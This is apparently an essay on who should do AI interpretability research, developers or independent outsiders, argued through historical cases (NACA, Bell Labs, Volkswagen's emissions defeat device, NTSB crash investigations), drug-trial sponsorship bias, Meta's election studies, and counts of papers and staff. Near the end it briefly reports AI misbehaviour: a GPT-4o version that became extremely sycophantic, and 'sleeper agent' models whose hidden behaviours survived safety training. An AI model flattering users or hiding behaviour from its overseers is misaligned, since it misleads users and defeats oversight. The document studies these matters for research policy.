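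The NACA was independent of manufacturers, but it had interests of its own because it depended on Congress for money. Its director of research, George Lewis, told the government's budget office that the cowling was the greatest single advance yet made in commercial aviation. The NACA also told the press that the cowling could save industry more each year than the government had ever spent on the NACA. In 1929, Congress approved a huge wind tunnel it had hesitated over the year before. An independent interpretability institute would face a similar temptation to promote its work when its grant came up for renewal.

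It could also take on its clients' priorities. According to Roland's NASA history, requests from industry risked drawing the laboratory towards short-term problems, because a company had to sell its next aircraft. Hansen's NASA history suggests that the need to keep industry and the military satisfied may also have led the NACA to miss chances to explore more radical ideas. One of its engineers later said that it could not have won major support for work on the jet engine before the Second World War.

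### One company doing the science and the device

At Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, the same group studied the physics of semiconductors and tried to build an amplifier from them. AT&T wanted something smaller and more reliable than the vacuum tubes that amplified its telephone signals. In 1945 William Shockley calculated that an electric field should change how well a thin piece of semiconductor conducts electricity, but the experiment failed to show this. The following year his colleague John Bardeen proposed that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the material underneath. The group set the amplifier aside to study the surface.

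That work led to the first transistor in December 1947, when Bardeen and Walter Brattain pressed two gold contacts against a piece of germanium and amplified a signal. The two of them made it, although a famous publicity photograph shows Shockley sitting at the apparatus while they stand. They thought much of the current flowed along the surface. Two months later another colleague, John Shive, put the contacts on opposite sides of a thin piece of germanium and the transistor still worked, so current could flow through the interior. Shockley had already worked out a design that used this effect. He published the theory in 1949, before Bell Labs had a good working version.

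This counts against any rule that explanations must come from outsiders. Under Aghion and colleagues' model, a university would have done the early physics, but a firm did it well, and moving back and forth between theory and device seems to have sped up both. Physicists at Purdue University, who had supplied some of the best germanium, came close. They had seen related effects without recognising what they could do with them.

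But Bell Labs was an unusual firm. AT&T had a regulated monopoly, so telephone customers provided a steady income for research that might take decades to pay off. Antitrust pressure also gave it a reason to share the technology. In 1952 it taught dozens of other companies to make transistors, for an advance of $25,000 each. Today's AI developers compete with one another and have no such guaranteed income.

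Bell Labs also needed outsiders to correct its work later. Around 2000, one of its physicists, Jan Hendrik Schön, published a series of remarkable results on new kinds of transistors. His colleagues had far better access to his work but missed the problem that physicists at other institutions noticed, which was that graphs from supposedly different experiments had identical random noise. Bell Labs then asked a panel led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University to investigate, and in 2002 the panel found that Schön had fabricated data.

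### When the maker may be at fault

From about 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, a harmful pollutant, in official laboratory tests. People inside the company already knew how the cars passed. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit that researches transport policy, commissioned a team at West Virginia University to measure what such cars emitted on the road. The ICCT expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe, so the team was not looking for fraud.

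The researchers rented or borrowed two Volkswagens and a BMW, put measuring equipment in the back and drove them around California, taking one as far as Seattle. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the other 5 to 20 times, while the BMW generally stayed within it. Yet the Volkswagens passed when tested on rollers in a California government laboratory. The team published these results in May 2014 without accusing anyone of cheating, because measurements at the exhaust pipe could not show why the cars behaved differently.

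Regulators took another 16 months to learn the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update, but the regulators found that emissions were still too high. They refused to approve the next year's models until they had an adequate explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed software to defeat the tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation describes how the software recognised a test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. Independent researchers later confirmed this by examining the software. One of them, Felix Domke, extracted the program from the engine computer of his own affected car and found the relevant code.

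The West Virginia team had what AI researchers call black-box access. This was enough to discover the discrepancy, because the team could test the cars in ordinary use and compare the results with the legal limit. Finding the cause required either access to the software or the power to make the company explain the discrepancy.

Air accident investigators have that power and also get the manufacturer's help. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, leads the investigation. Its staff cannot know every aircraft as well as the people who designed it, so it may appoint as "parties" organisations whose staff or products were involved in the accident and which can supply useful technical experts. These usually include the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the industry,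 takes part by right. Nobody who also acts for people claiming damages or for an insurer may represent a party.

The parties' experts join working groups on subjects such as engines or flight controls, each under an NTSB investigator. They see the evidence as it emerges and check the group's factual notes. The board's staff then analyse the evidence without them. Each party may submit its own proposed conclusions, but the board members decide the probable cause and publish the report. By law, nobody can use that report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes cooperation less risky for the companies.

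USAir Flight 427, a Boeing 737, crashed near Pittsburgh in September 1994, killing all 132 people on board. Investigators suspected the rudder but at first could not make its control valve fail. In 1996 they chilled the valve unit and pumped hot fluid into it, and it jammed. Boeing's engineers found from the test readings that such a jam could move the rudder in the opposite direction from the pilot's command. Boeing still argued that the evidence did not show that this had caused the crash, and suggested that a pilot might have pushed the wrong pedal. In March 1999 the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the rudder had most likely reversed. The board was able to overrule Boeing even though the company's own engineers had supplied an essential part of the explanation.

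Researchers at RAND, whom the board commissioned to review the system in the late 1990s, warned that the companies most likely to be parties are also the most likely to be sued over the crash. They recommended that the board make more use of experts with no stake in the result. Parties also sometimes break the rules. In 2024 the board cut off Boeing's access to information from an investigation into a panel that had blown out of a 737 in flight, because Boeing had told reporters about unpublished findings.

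An equivalent for interpretability would let the developer's staff help explain an AI incident while a public body chose the questions, controlled the evidence and published the answer. This would require a law, since today's agreements between developers and outside assessors are voluntary. People would also have to notice the incidents. A plane crash is hard to conceal, but an AI model that gives thousands of people subtly biased advice might never prompt an investigation.

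### How far the cases carry over to AI models

Bell Labs and Volkswagen seem to support opposite answers, but the companies had different incentives. AT&T needed to understand the transistor to make a good one, while Volkswagen would lose money as soon as anyone else understood its software. An AI developer can have both incentives. It has good reason to find out why a model fails at a task its customers pay for, and less reason to publish evidence that a model already on sale is unsafe. So the cases better support dividing the work according to what the developer stands to lose than giving all of it to one group.

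These six cases are still weak evidence. All are famous partly because somebody eventually found the explanation. Few people write histories of outsiders who studied a machine for years and got nowhere, or of faults that a company's own engineers found and quietly fixed. The times in the table also don't show whether insiders or outsiders were more skilled, because the physicists at Bell Labs could build on two decades of quantum theory, while Vane's predecessors lacked the basic chemistry. Statistical studies that compare many sponsored and independent drug trials are a better way to estimate how much a maker's interest distorts research.

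The most important difference from closed AI models is that outsiders could get hold of most of these products. Vane could use aspirin without asking Bayer, the West Virginia team could rent a car, and Domke could take apart the computer in his own car. A closed AI model stays on the developer's computers even when a researcher pays to use it, and the developer can see what the researcher asks, close the account or replace the model halfway through the study. Researchers can test the model's behaviour, as the West Virginia team did with cars, but they cannot look inside it for the cause, as Domke did. Outsiders can obtain and study open-weight models, but an explanation of one may not hold for the closed model that most people use.

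AI models also go out of use much sooner. Aspirin was still on sale when Vane explained how it worked, and airlines were still flying the 737 when the NTSB finished its report on Flight 427, but AI developers often replace their leading models within a year. An outsider who began with no access and took as long as the NTSB did would probably be explaining a model that hardly anyone still used.

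## Counts and interviews: where the work is done and what researchers say they lack

The number of interpretability researchers who risk explaining a model that hardly anyone still uses depends on who employs them and what they can access. Counts of papers and staff show roughly where researchers work, and their own accounts give some idea of what they lack.

### A university field that a company named

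University researchers were looking inside neural networks decades before anyone called it mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the work to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network could learn to represent a concept across many neurons. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman tracked how a network's activations changed as it read a sentence word by word. In 2014, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found that the early layers of an image-recognition network detected edges, while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns.

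By the late 2010s, image recognition researchers mostly made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a network's answer. Language researchers more often used probes, for example to test whether a model's activations contained the grammar of a sentence. The language researchers had their own workshop from 2018 and their own track at the field's main conference from 2020, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of how the field divided.

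In March 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI began publishing online articles in which they tried to explain an image network neuron by neuron. Olah called this work "mechanistic" to distinguish it from saliency maps, which many researchers had begun to distrust. Members of the team then moved to Anthropic and in 2021 began studying language models. University researchers had been doing similar work on those models for about five years.

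Many of the people who took up Olah's approach came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. They were often drawn in by arguments that AI might cause a catastrophe. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and some people in the AI safety community argued against publishing at all, because it might speed up dangerous AI. Volunteers could take part without a university post or a company job. In 2020 someone writing as "nostalgebraist" introduced the logit lens, a method still widely used. It converts a model's activations partway through a computation into words as if the model had finished, which shows how the answer takes shape. The non-profit training programme MATS has brought newcomers into the field since 2021, and in 2024 EleutherAI, also a non-profit, announced sparse autoencoders for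 every layer of one of Meta's open-weight models.

The two communities knew little of each other and duplicated work. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a language researcher at the Technion in Israel, complained publicly that a new paper ignored about five years of earlier research. Newcomers also credited a 2022 paper with activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the technique to two papers from 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the older community, so they may be quicker to notice what the newcomers missed. But they also credit Anthropic's researchers with a real advance in explaining how pairs of components inside a language model work together. Earlier studies had described the components one at a time.

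Zollman's model suggests that some separation between groups can help, because it keeps unpopular ideas alive. In interpretability research, separation seems to have led groups to duplicate many of each other's ideas. But the field then began to follow one company closely. When Anthropic published promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023, other groups quickly published many follow-up papers, although language researchers had been working on related methods since at least 2018.

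The newcomers also brought millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. By 2024 many university researchers were calling their existing work mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues, who include Saphra, describe the communities as increasingly converging under that name. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, still thought in 2025 that academics and safety researchers talked to each other less than they should.

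### What counts of papers can show

Research on "mechanistic interpretability" is hard to count because people use the term differently. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses. The strictest covers only research that establishes causes inside a model, and the loosest covers all interpretability research. One of the four depends on who wrote a paper rather than what is in it.

The totals therefore vary widely. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found 24 papers by searching for the phrase in Web of Science, a database of academic publications. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers in 2025 across three venues, 3.7 times as many as the year before. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for doing such research, draws on about 13,000 studies, including blog posts that academic databases leave out. Growth within one count is more informative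 than the size of any of them. The mechanistic share of explainability research is also useful. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) used a language model to classify explainability papers at the three main machine-learning conferences and found that about 19% were mechanistic.

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked up who employed each author on papers about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). From 9,439 papers, they selected those whose titles or abstracts contained words such as "safety" or "interpretability", then used an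 OpenAI model to remove any that weren't about safety or reliability, which left 1,178 papers.

Many of these papers have authors at several institutions, so credit for each paper was also divided among its authors' employers. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper and half its citations.

| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 795 | 383 |
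| The same, divided by authorship | 438 | 255 |
| All generative AI papers, divided by authorship | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Citations to all generative AI papers | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Citations per paper | 22 | 78 |

The universities wrote more safety papers, but safety made up a larger share of the companies' output, about one paper in six compared with about one in eight for the universities. The companies' papers also attracted far more attention, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each receiving more citations for safety work than any of the six universities.

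These figures count interpretability together with transparency, which covers anything that makes AI systems more understandable or accountable. The combined category ranks behind testing and alignment (making models behave as people intend) in the companies' output. Each paper could go into only one category, so a paper that used interpretability to study deception might have been counted as alignment.

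The choice of institutions matters even more. When Nanda recommended university groups to 80,000 Hours, he named David Bau's at Northeastern and Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas's at Harvard, but the sample includes neither university. It also leaves out start-ups and non-profits. The study is good evidence about the five large companies and six large universities it covers, but it probably understates how much interpretability research happens outside developers.

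Citations are a poor guide to who did the most useful work. Strauss and colleagues note that their data omit one OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations and record only 17,709 citations for OpenAI in total. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that 12% of industry-funded papers published between 2018 and 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. But industry-funded papers mostly cite other industry-funded papers, so some of the companies' lead comes from citing one another.

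### What a paper count misses

A company can learn how its model works without publishing what it finds. Strauss and colleagues found signs that public research fell between 2023 and 2024 at several institutions, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and cite press reports that the company may have been withholding work from competitors. If so, its share of papers would fall even as its researchers learned more. Databases also miss some of the papers that companies do publish. The database used for most of the study contained none from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues collected them from the company's website.

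Joint work is also hard to count. Belinda Li, one of the 27 people who wrote *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lists both MIT and Anthropic as employers. Strauss and colleagues' method would assign her entirely to one. Researchers also change jobs, and a paper written at a university may owe a lot to what its author learned at a company.

Even so, universities and companies write far fewer AI papers together than they would if authors teamed up at random. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that joint papers among AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 appeared at only about 23% to 37% of the random rate. The exact figure is uncertain because some papers whose authors' employers were initially unknown turned out to be joint, but the rate stayed fairly steady as the number of papers grew. People who want developers and outsiders to share interpretability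 research are therefore asking for a kind of collaboration that is uncommon in AI research generally.

The count of papers also lets us check a common argument for universities, that they study what companies neglect. Strauss and colleagues searched for papers on risks that appear once people are using AI, such as medical errors and misinformation. These made up 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers. The gap was wider on misinformation, with 53 university papers and 8 company papers. But 6% is a small share, so academic freedom alone hasn't led many researchers to these risks. Strauss and colleagues attribute part of this to a lack of data from systems in use. They belong to a project that wants AI companies to disclose more, though a larger difference between universities and companies would have helped their case more.

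### Who employs interpretability researchers

Staff numbers avoid some of these problems, because they include people who never publish. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated how many people worked full-time at each organisation doing technical AI safety research. Ten organisations have interpretability as their main category, with 122 people between them. Sorting these by employer gives:

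| Type of employer | Organisations and estimated staff | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Anthropic (40) | 40 |
| Start-ups | Goodfire (29), Tilde (5), Guide Labs (4) | 38 |
| Non-profits and small research groups | Transluce (15), Timaeus (8), Simplex (2), Decode Research (2) | 27 |
| Universities | David Bau's group (12), Max Tegmark's group (5) | 17 |

Developers' share of the field is uncertain because the estimates put each organisation in a single category. All 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability staff, while Google DeepMind's 30 and OpenAI's 15 come under other headings, although both companies have interpretability teams. On these estimates, developers employ between about a third of the field (40 of 122 people), if none of those 45 work on interpretability, and about half (85 of 167), if all of them do.

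The true share is probably lower, because the table leaves out most academics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists authors from twelve universities, and only one of those, MIT, has a group in the table. The table started from organisations known to the AI safety community, so it largely follows the old division between that community and university language researchers. McAleese based the numbers on team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and described them as intuitive guesses. Readers also thought the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low.

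Attendance at meetings also suggests a much larger field. A mechanistic interpretability workshop at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 drew over 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a successor, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. Some of them will have been curious visitors. Submission counts are no better as a measure of new research, since the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's call for papers, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, invited work that other conferences had already accepted.

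Developers' lead is much clearer in the models themselves. Eastwood, in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, summarises a 2023 paper by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, who found that industry produced 96% of the largest AI models in a given year and 91% of leading benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Industry's models were on average 29 times larger than those from universities. About 70% of people with a PhD in AI went to work in industry, up from 20% two decades earlier, while the number of university research staff had barely changed since 2006.

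These figures are several years old and cover AI research in general, but they still matter for interpretability because anyone who wants to explain one of the largest models almost always has to explain a company's model. Ahmed also worries that young academics will work towards the benchmarks industry has set and stop thinking about problems differently, which is close to what happened to the heart researchers in Holman and Bruner's account.

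Thompson contrasts AI with drug research, where universities can look for targets in the body that a drug might act on and companies can pay for the clinical trials. He thinks AI work is harder to divide, because each new version of a chatbot builds on the whole of the existing model. That is a good objection to dividing the work of building AI, but interpretability is easier to divide. A researcher can develop a method on a small open-weight model, and somebody else can apply it to a large closed one. But if the method fails on the closed model, its inventor can't examine that model to find out why.

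### What outside researchers say they lack

Well before today's access agreements, researchers were asking for something between a chat window and a full copy of the weights. In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (October 2023), Bucknall and Trager investigated what access outside researchers needed to study the most advanced systems. Developers had mostly stopped releasing such models, partly for commercial reasons and partly to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. As a compromise, Bucknall and Trager proposed structured access, in which a developer gives researchers the minimum access their work requires.

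They distinguished several things a researcher might want to do with a model, including sampling from it, inspecting it, fine-tuning it and modifying it. Sampling might be enough for a study of chatbots' political opinions, but most mechanistic interpretability requires inspecting or modifying the model. A single standard for "researcher access" would probably exclude interpretability researchers.

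Outsiders also lack information that isn't in the model. Strauss and colleagues list usage records, safety incident reports, fine-tuning data and internal test results. An interpretability researcher could invent a method without some of these, but choosing which behaviour to explain is harder without them because only the developer knows what has been going wrong. They also observe that companies typically require approval before publication when they partner with academics. Researchers who accept such terms are no longer independent by the definition used here.

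Some requests are more modest. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that developers label model versions clearly and keep them stable, so that the model doesn't change during a study. It also recommends "safe harbour" policies, which protect researchers who look for faults in good faith, and a quick way to appeal when a company restricts an account. For governments, it recommends setting up an access programme with an independent body between researchers and developers.

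There is little newer survey evidence on the subject. *Position* surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about explainability, but asked about methods rather than access. Meanwhile, outsiders have a new reason to want the latest models, because AI can now do research as well as be studied. *Model access for third-parties*, an online essay, argues that the gap between what employees and outsiders can use may grow, and that closing it would let outside safety researchers use billions of dollars' worth of AI labour.

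### What researchers think universities are for

Interpretability is still one of the cheaper ways into AI research. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a beginner can learn the basics from free tutorials and run early experiments on free computing resources. He has supervised about 50 people, and says weekly meetings are often enough for newcomers to produce papers for top conferences within three or four months. He suggests that they take an open-weight model with some bad behaviour and see whether interpretability can detect it and suggest a fix. Nanda heads a company team and might have reason to play down what universities can do, so his enthusiasm carries some weight. But he is describing work on open-weight models, which doesn't show that someone outside Google could explain its latest Gemini model.

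Nanda also values disagreement about what to study. He no longer thinks that completely reverse-engineering a model is the most important goal, because attempts so far have fallen well short. He argues against it publicly because he thinks too many people still pursue it, but he wants some of those who believe in it to continue. Universities are the natural place for them now that two of the largest developers have moved on to other goals. A doctoral student can spend several years on an unfashionable idea but also needs publications, and this work has often been hard to publish because it is qualitative and has no benchmark to beat.

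Academics often hear from people in industry that methods developed on small models are irrelevant to large ones. In *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry* (Raffel, 2026), the academic machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel agrees that many methods stop working at larger scales. But he argues that most people who use machine learning work at fairly small scales, so a method that helps them is useful even if it doesn't work on the largest models. Methods also fail for reasons other than size. When Raffel and colleagues tested published improvements to the transformer, the design behind most language models, in a new implementation, most brought no benefit. He recommends trying each new method on many models and in several codebases.

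That advice suits interpretability well. A university group with a dozen open-weight models can test whether a method works on models other than the one its inventors used, while a company has little reason to spend time on its competitors' models. Raffel's defence of small-scale work is weaker when the aim is to explain a particular large system, because an explanation of one model may not hold for another.

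Raffel mainly objects to the assumption that research is useful only if it helps industry. In some of his own work, he tries to help scattered communities build powerful models together without a large company. A former colleague at Google told him the project suited a university very well because no large company would do it. More recently he has wanted to study the risks of AI, which he calls "often directionally opposed to industry". This idea of academic work is more demanding than the one in Aghion and colleagues' model, where universities do the early research and firms eventually turn it into products. Raffel's kind of university would keep studying questions that no firm wants answered, even if they were close to a product. But in interpretability, studying them would often require access that only the firm can give.

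In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford answers critics who doubt that interpretability is worth doing anywhere. He wrote it for a meeting of academic and industry researchers organised by Anthropic and the start-up Goodfire. Some sceptics think the best models will always be too complicated to explain. Potts replies that people built neural networks and can examine every part of them, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up. Others say engineers need results, not theories. Potts compares this to structural engineers deciding they don't need models of wind.

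Potts also disputes the claim that interpretability has never improved a model. Zeiler and Fergus used their method for looking inside image networks to find a better network. Later, studies of how language models track word order helped researchers design models that can read much longer texts. Potts counts such studies as interpretability "in a broad sense", which makes his position easier to defend but gives less support to mechanistic interpretability.

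Potts finds it hardest to answer the criticism that interpretability has done little for safety. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he says, he would rely in the near term on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and invest in interpretability for the longer term. Nanda was more positive at around the same time, because simple probes could already detect harmful requests with little computation. Potts advises the field to develop deeper theory, study things people care about, improve more models and "diversify away from AI safety". Universities are well placed to develop the theory and pursue the uses he sees in linguistics and cognitive science. Diversifying could also help protect the field's funding, some of which Saphra and Wiegreffe warn could disappear if the safety community lost interest.

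Potts's main example is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that became extremely sycophantic in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions the model receives. Potts writes that no examination of the model's internals warned of the problem or helped fix it, "as far as the public knows". He needed that qualification because only OpenAI knows whether its researchers looked inside the model.

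## What sponsorship and employment do to research findings

Outsiders can't see a company's unpublished findings, but they can compare the published findings of researchers it pays with those of researchers it doesn't. No one seems to have made this comparison for interpretability research. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that medical researchers have been able to make it hundreds of times because most drug trials list their funders and many test similar treatments in similar ways.

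### Drug trials and the companies that pay for them

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017, combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials. The reviewers expressed each comparison as a risk ratio, or how often something happened in sponsored studies divided by how often it happened in the rest.

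| What the studies reported or did | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found that the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Reached a favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Found favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Drew conclusions that agreed with their own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Kept patients and staff properly unaware of who got which treatment | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

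If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The figure for harms comes from only four papers, and its interval is too wide to show whether sponsored studies are more or less reassuring than independent ones.

The reviewers found no difference between company-sponsored and other studies in whether they assigned patients to treatments at random, whether staff could predict the next assignment, how well they followed patients up, or whether they left out outcomes they had planned to report. Sponsored studies did better at keeping people unaware of who got which treatment. Cochrane concludes that there is an industry bias that standard checks of study quality can't explain.

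A company can bias the evidence without running any trial badly. It might compare its new drug with too small a dose of a rival drug, and could still conduct the trial flawlessly. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) reports that Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, and her colleagues list several other opportunities for bias, including how sponsors frame the question, analyse the data and word the conclusions.

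Sponsors can also leave whole studies unpublished. If a company runs 20 sound trials, 10 of which favour its product, and publishes those 10 but only 5 of the others, readers see favourable results in 67% of the published trials, when the true rate is 50%. The published rate is 1.33 times the true rate, a gap about as large as the one in Cochrane's figures. Nobody could detect this bias by examining the 15 published trials one at a time.

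Part of the gap may arise without bias. Large trials are expensive, so a company will mostly pay for them when earlier results suggest that its drug works, and such trials ought to succeed more often. That doesn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often.

Sharing the cost of a trial with other funders may make its results slightly less likely to favour the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that industry funded alone and in 80% of those that also had other funding. The other funders did not necessarily cause the difference, because companies may look for partners mainly when they are less sure of a drug. Publishing a trial's full protocol, its detailed plan, made no clear difference. The results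 favoured the sponsor in 90% of the trials that published one and in 84% of the rest.

The gap was far wider for passive smoking. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 review articles on whether it harms health. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it does not, compared with 10 of the other 75. Barnes and Bero accounted for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, and only industry ties predicted the conclusion. Tobacco companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the harm, much as the drug company does in Holman and Bruner's simulation.

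People who write reviews have more freedom than people who run trials, because they decide which studies to include and how much weight to give each. Interpretability researchers also have a good deal of this freedom, because they choose which of a model's millions of features to show readers and what to call them.

### Meta's election studies

A company can also influence research by people it doesn't pay. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began working with academics in early 2020 to study how its platforms affected that year's American election. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics and chose 15 others, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

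The formal terms gave the academics considerable independence from Meta. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it could not censor findings. The academic lead authors had the final say over the writing (University of Texas at Austin, *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*). Meta covered the research costs, but the academics took no money from the company. When the first papers came out, Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) described the academics as having had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

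The project's official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, attended more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He said in an interview, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), that he found the studies rigorous and trustworthy. But he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not think others should copy it.

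Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them handle the raw data. Stroud and Tucker's team turned down Meta's money, so Meta's staff held the users' data and ran the analyses while the academics checked the code and watched on shared screens. An interpretability researcher could face the same choice if a developer opens its models only to people on its payroll.

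The academics also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what was possible. One team wanted network data, which shows who was connected to whom, and understood that Meta had refused. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used it. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything. Wagner couldn't tell whether the network data episode was an example of this or a misunderstanding. He did see Meta's researchers offer suggestions freely, though, when the teams discussed methods.

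Meta also influenced the order of publication. The teams planned 17 papers, and Meta's researchers suggested starting with the experiments, which they had told Wagner were the least likely to show large effects. There were good reasons to agree, since experiments were quicker to analyse and more attractive to leading journals. But the first four papers, published in July 2023, led to headlines suggesting that Facebook hadn't ruined politics. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said they added to evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to this interpretation, and Wagner agreed that Clegg had gone beyond what the papers showed.

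A dispute about the results themselves followed. In one experiment, from 24 September to 23 December 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues showed some Facebook users the newest posts first and compared this feed with the one produced by Facebook's usual algorithm. The algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment, many of them to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi's team found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in roughly the same period.

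To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose 10 of every 100 posts in the newest-first feed were untrustworthy. The algorithmic feed would have had 5.9 per 100. If the emergency changes had cut that number by 24%, the ordinary algorithm would have shown 5.9 ÷ 0.76, or about 7.8, and its advantage over the newest-first feed would shrink from 41% to 22%. The true correction could be larger or smaller, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the changes did not last for the whole experiment. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of the emergency changes, based on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. One of the changes demoted posts that matched keywords for voter fraud, and Meta switched it off on 30 November.

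Guess and colleagues stood by their study and noted their earlier warning that a different algorithm might give different results. Even if they are right, readers needed to know about the emergency changes, and Meta was in the best position to list them. Bagchi and colleagues could question the result only because Meta had separately shared a large dataset with researchers, which it has not updated since 2022. Bagchi and colleagues also observe that platforms don't register changes to their algorithms the way scientists register experiments in advance, so a company that knew it was under study could improve its product for the study.

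Developers of closed AI models can change a model's standing instructions or the filters around it without altering its weights, and an outside researcher might mistake the effect for something the model had learned. A dated log of such changes would take little effort to keep and would protect both developers and researchers from disputes over what caused a result.

### Moller's case against taking company papers at face value

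Clegg's statement came from Meta's management, and readers could compare it with papers by academics. When a developer explains its own model, the same company often supplies both the finding and the account of why it matters. Moller wants readers to separate the finding from the authority it gives the company. In the research on "emotion concepts", Anthropic's scientists identified patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with emotions such as fear and desperation, and argued that these patterns affect the model's behaviour. Readers may go beyond that scientific claim and conclude that Anthropic understands Claude well enough to keep it under control, which would need separate evidence. An experiment in which a "desperation" pattern changes Claude's behaviour doesn't show that anyone would notice the pattern during a customer's conversation, or what they would do about it.

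Moller makes the same point about Anthropic's work on "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviours that survived safety training. The warning is useful, but it fits almost any result. An alarming finding makes the company's experts seem necessary and a reassuring one makes them seem competent, so neither could count as evidence against the theory. Moller also has an interest in the argument, since the essay ends by inviting readers to subscribe to a new publication about who gets to explain AI. A developer's report that a method it had promoted had failed would be harder to reconcile with the theory. Google DeepMind published such a report in 2025, when its interpretability team described disappointing results for sparse autoencoders after investing heavily in them. One such paper shows that a company can publish bad news about its own methods, but not how much bad news it leaves unpublished.

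Researchers could measure the bias, though less easily than in medicine, because company and university researchers usually study different models and have no agreed test of success. But Cochrane's comparison of conclusions with results requires only the papers. Researchers could remove the authors' names and employers from a few hundred interpretability papers and ask experts to judge whether each conclusion goes further than the evidence. They could also compare how well a method performs when company staff and outsiders each apply it to the same open-weight model.

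### What AI companies let people publish

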